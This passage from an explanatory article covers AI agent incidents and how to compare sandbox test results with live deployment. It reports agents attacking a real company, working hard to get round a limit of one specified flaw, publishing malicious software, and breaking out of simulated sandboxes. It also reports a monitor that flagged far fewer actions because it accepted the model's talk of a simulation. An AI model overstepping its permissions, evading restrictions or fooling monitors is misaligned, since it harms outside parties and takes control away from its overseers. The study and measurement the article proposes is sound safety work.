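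The Opus 4.7 incident fits this reading well. The model's instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. In reruns, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was an established business made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero, so one more sentence in the instructions might have prevented the attack.

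The OpenAI case fits less well, because ExploitGym's instructions did limit agents to one specified flaw. METR found that the agents discussed this limit at length and put enormous effort into getting around it. Mythos 5 also didn't need a rule to recognize that publishing malicious software was wrong, since it had written that it was wrong before publishing it.

The best evidence that both the model and the set-up affect what agents do comes from changing one while holding the other fixed. Anthropic gave eight models the same flawed set-up, with ordinary software and data tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. The share of runs in which they tried to get out ranged from 0% for Mythos 5.1 to 70% for Sonnet 4.6. In OpenAI's comparison, changing the harness and instructions changed the rate more than 100-fold. Desai is right that the companies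 are responsible, but they are responsible for how they train their models as well as how they configure them.

The dispute matters to other organizations because, if configuration fully explained the incidents, a company that set its permissions correctly could ignore them. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack, and its released models have safeguards that the tests lacked. But in its sandbox test, nobody assigned the model any hacking either. An agent at the wholesaler that can't finish a job with the access it has will face the same choice between giving up and getting around its restrictions.

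### Measuring the same agent in both places

Nobody has yet published measurements of the same agent in both a simulation and monitored live use, a comparison that would settle how well test results transfer. OpenAI compared two kinds of test, and Anthropic compared real incidents with simulations it built afterward, but neither started with an agent doing ordinary work.

The wholesaler could do this on a small scale. For several months, its support agent would handle real requests, while software held every address change until an employee had checked it. Each night, engineers would load that day's e-mails and records into the sandbox and run the agent on them with the same model version, instructions and permissions. Reviewers who didn't know which runs were live would count the incorrect edits in each run.

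Suppose the agent proposed 30 wrong edits in 10,000 live requests and 12 in 10,000 sandbox requests. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so the company would know that its sandbox tests understated the live error rate by more than half. Engineers could then change one thing at a time, such as session length or colleagues' replies, to see what closed the gap. They should also record how often the agent's written reasoning mentions a test in each setting. If it did so in most sandbox runs but hardly ever in live ones, evaluation awareness would be the first explanation to check.

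Reviewers shouldn't rely on an agent's reasoning to decide whether its actions were acceptable. When Anthropic applied one of its monitoring systems to the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's talk of a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

Severe failures are too rare to compare between tests and deployment, and no one should let a live agent commit them just to measure them. The company would have to count smaller oversteps instead, such as opening a record the task didn't require. Whether these predict serious harm is uncertain. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning throughout its models' training, but couldn't tell how closely they were related to the severe form in the Mythos 5 incident.

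AI developers could run the comparison on a far larger scale, since they have both the tests and the live traffic. METR wants them to log agent incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If developers published how often a model version oversteps in live use beside its test results, a buyer could see whether a model that oversteps in 3% of tests does so in 3%, 0.1% or 20% of real tasks.
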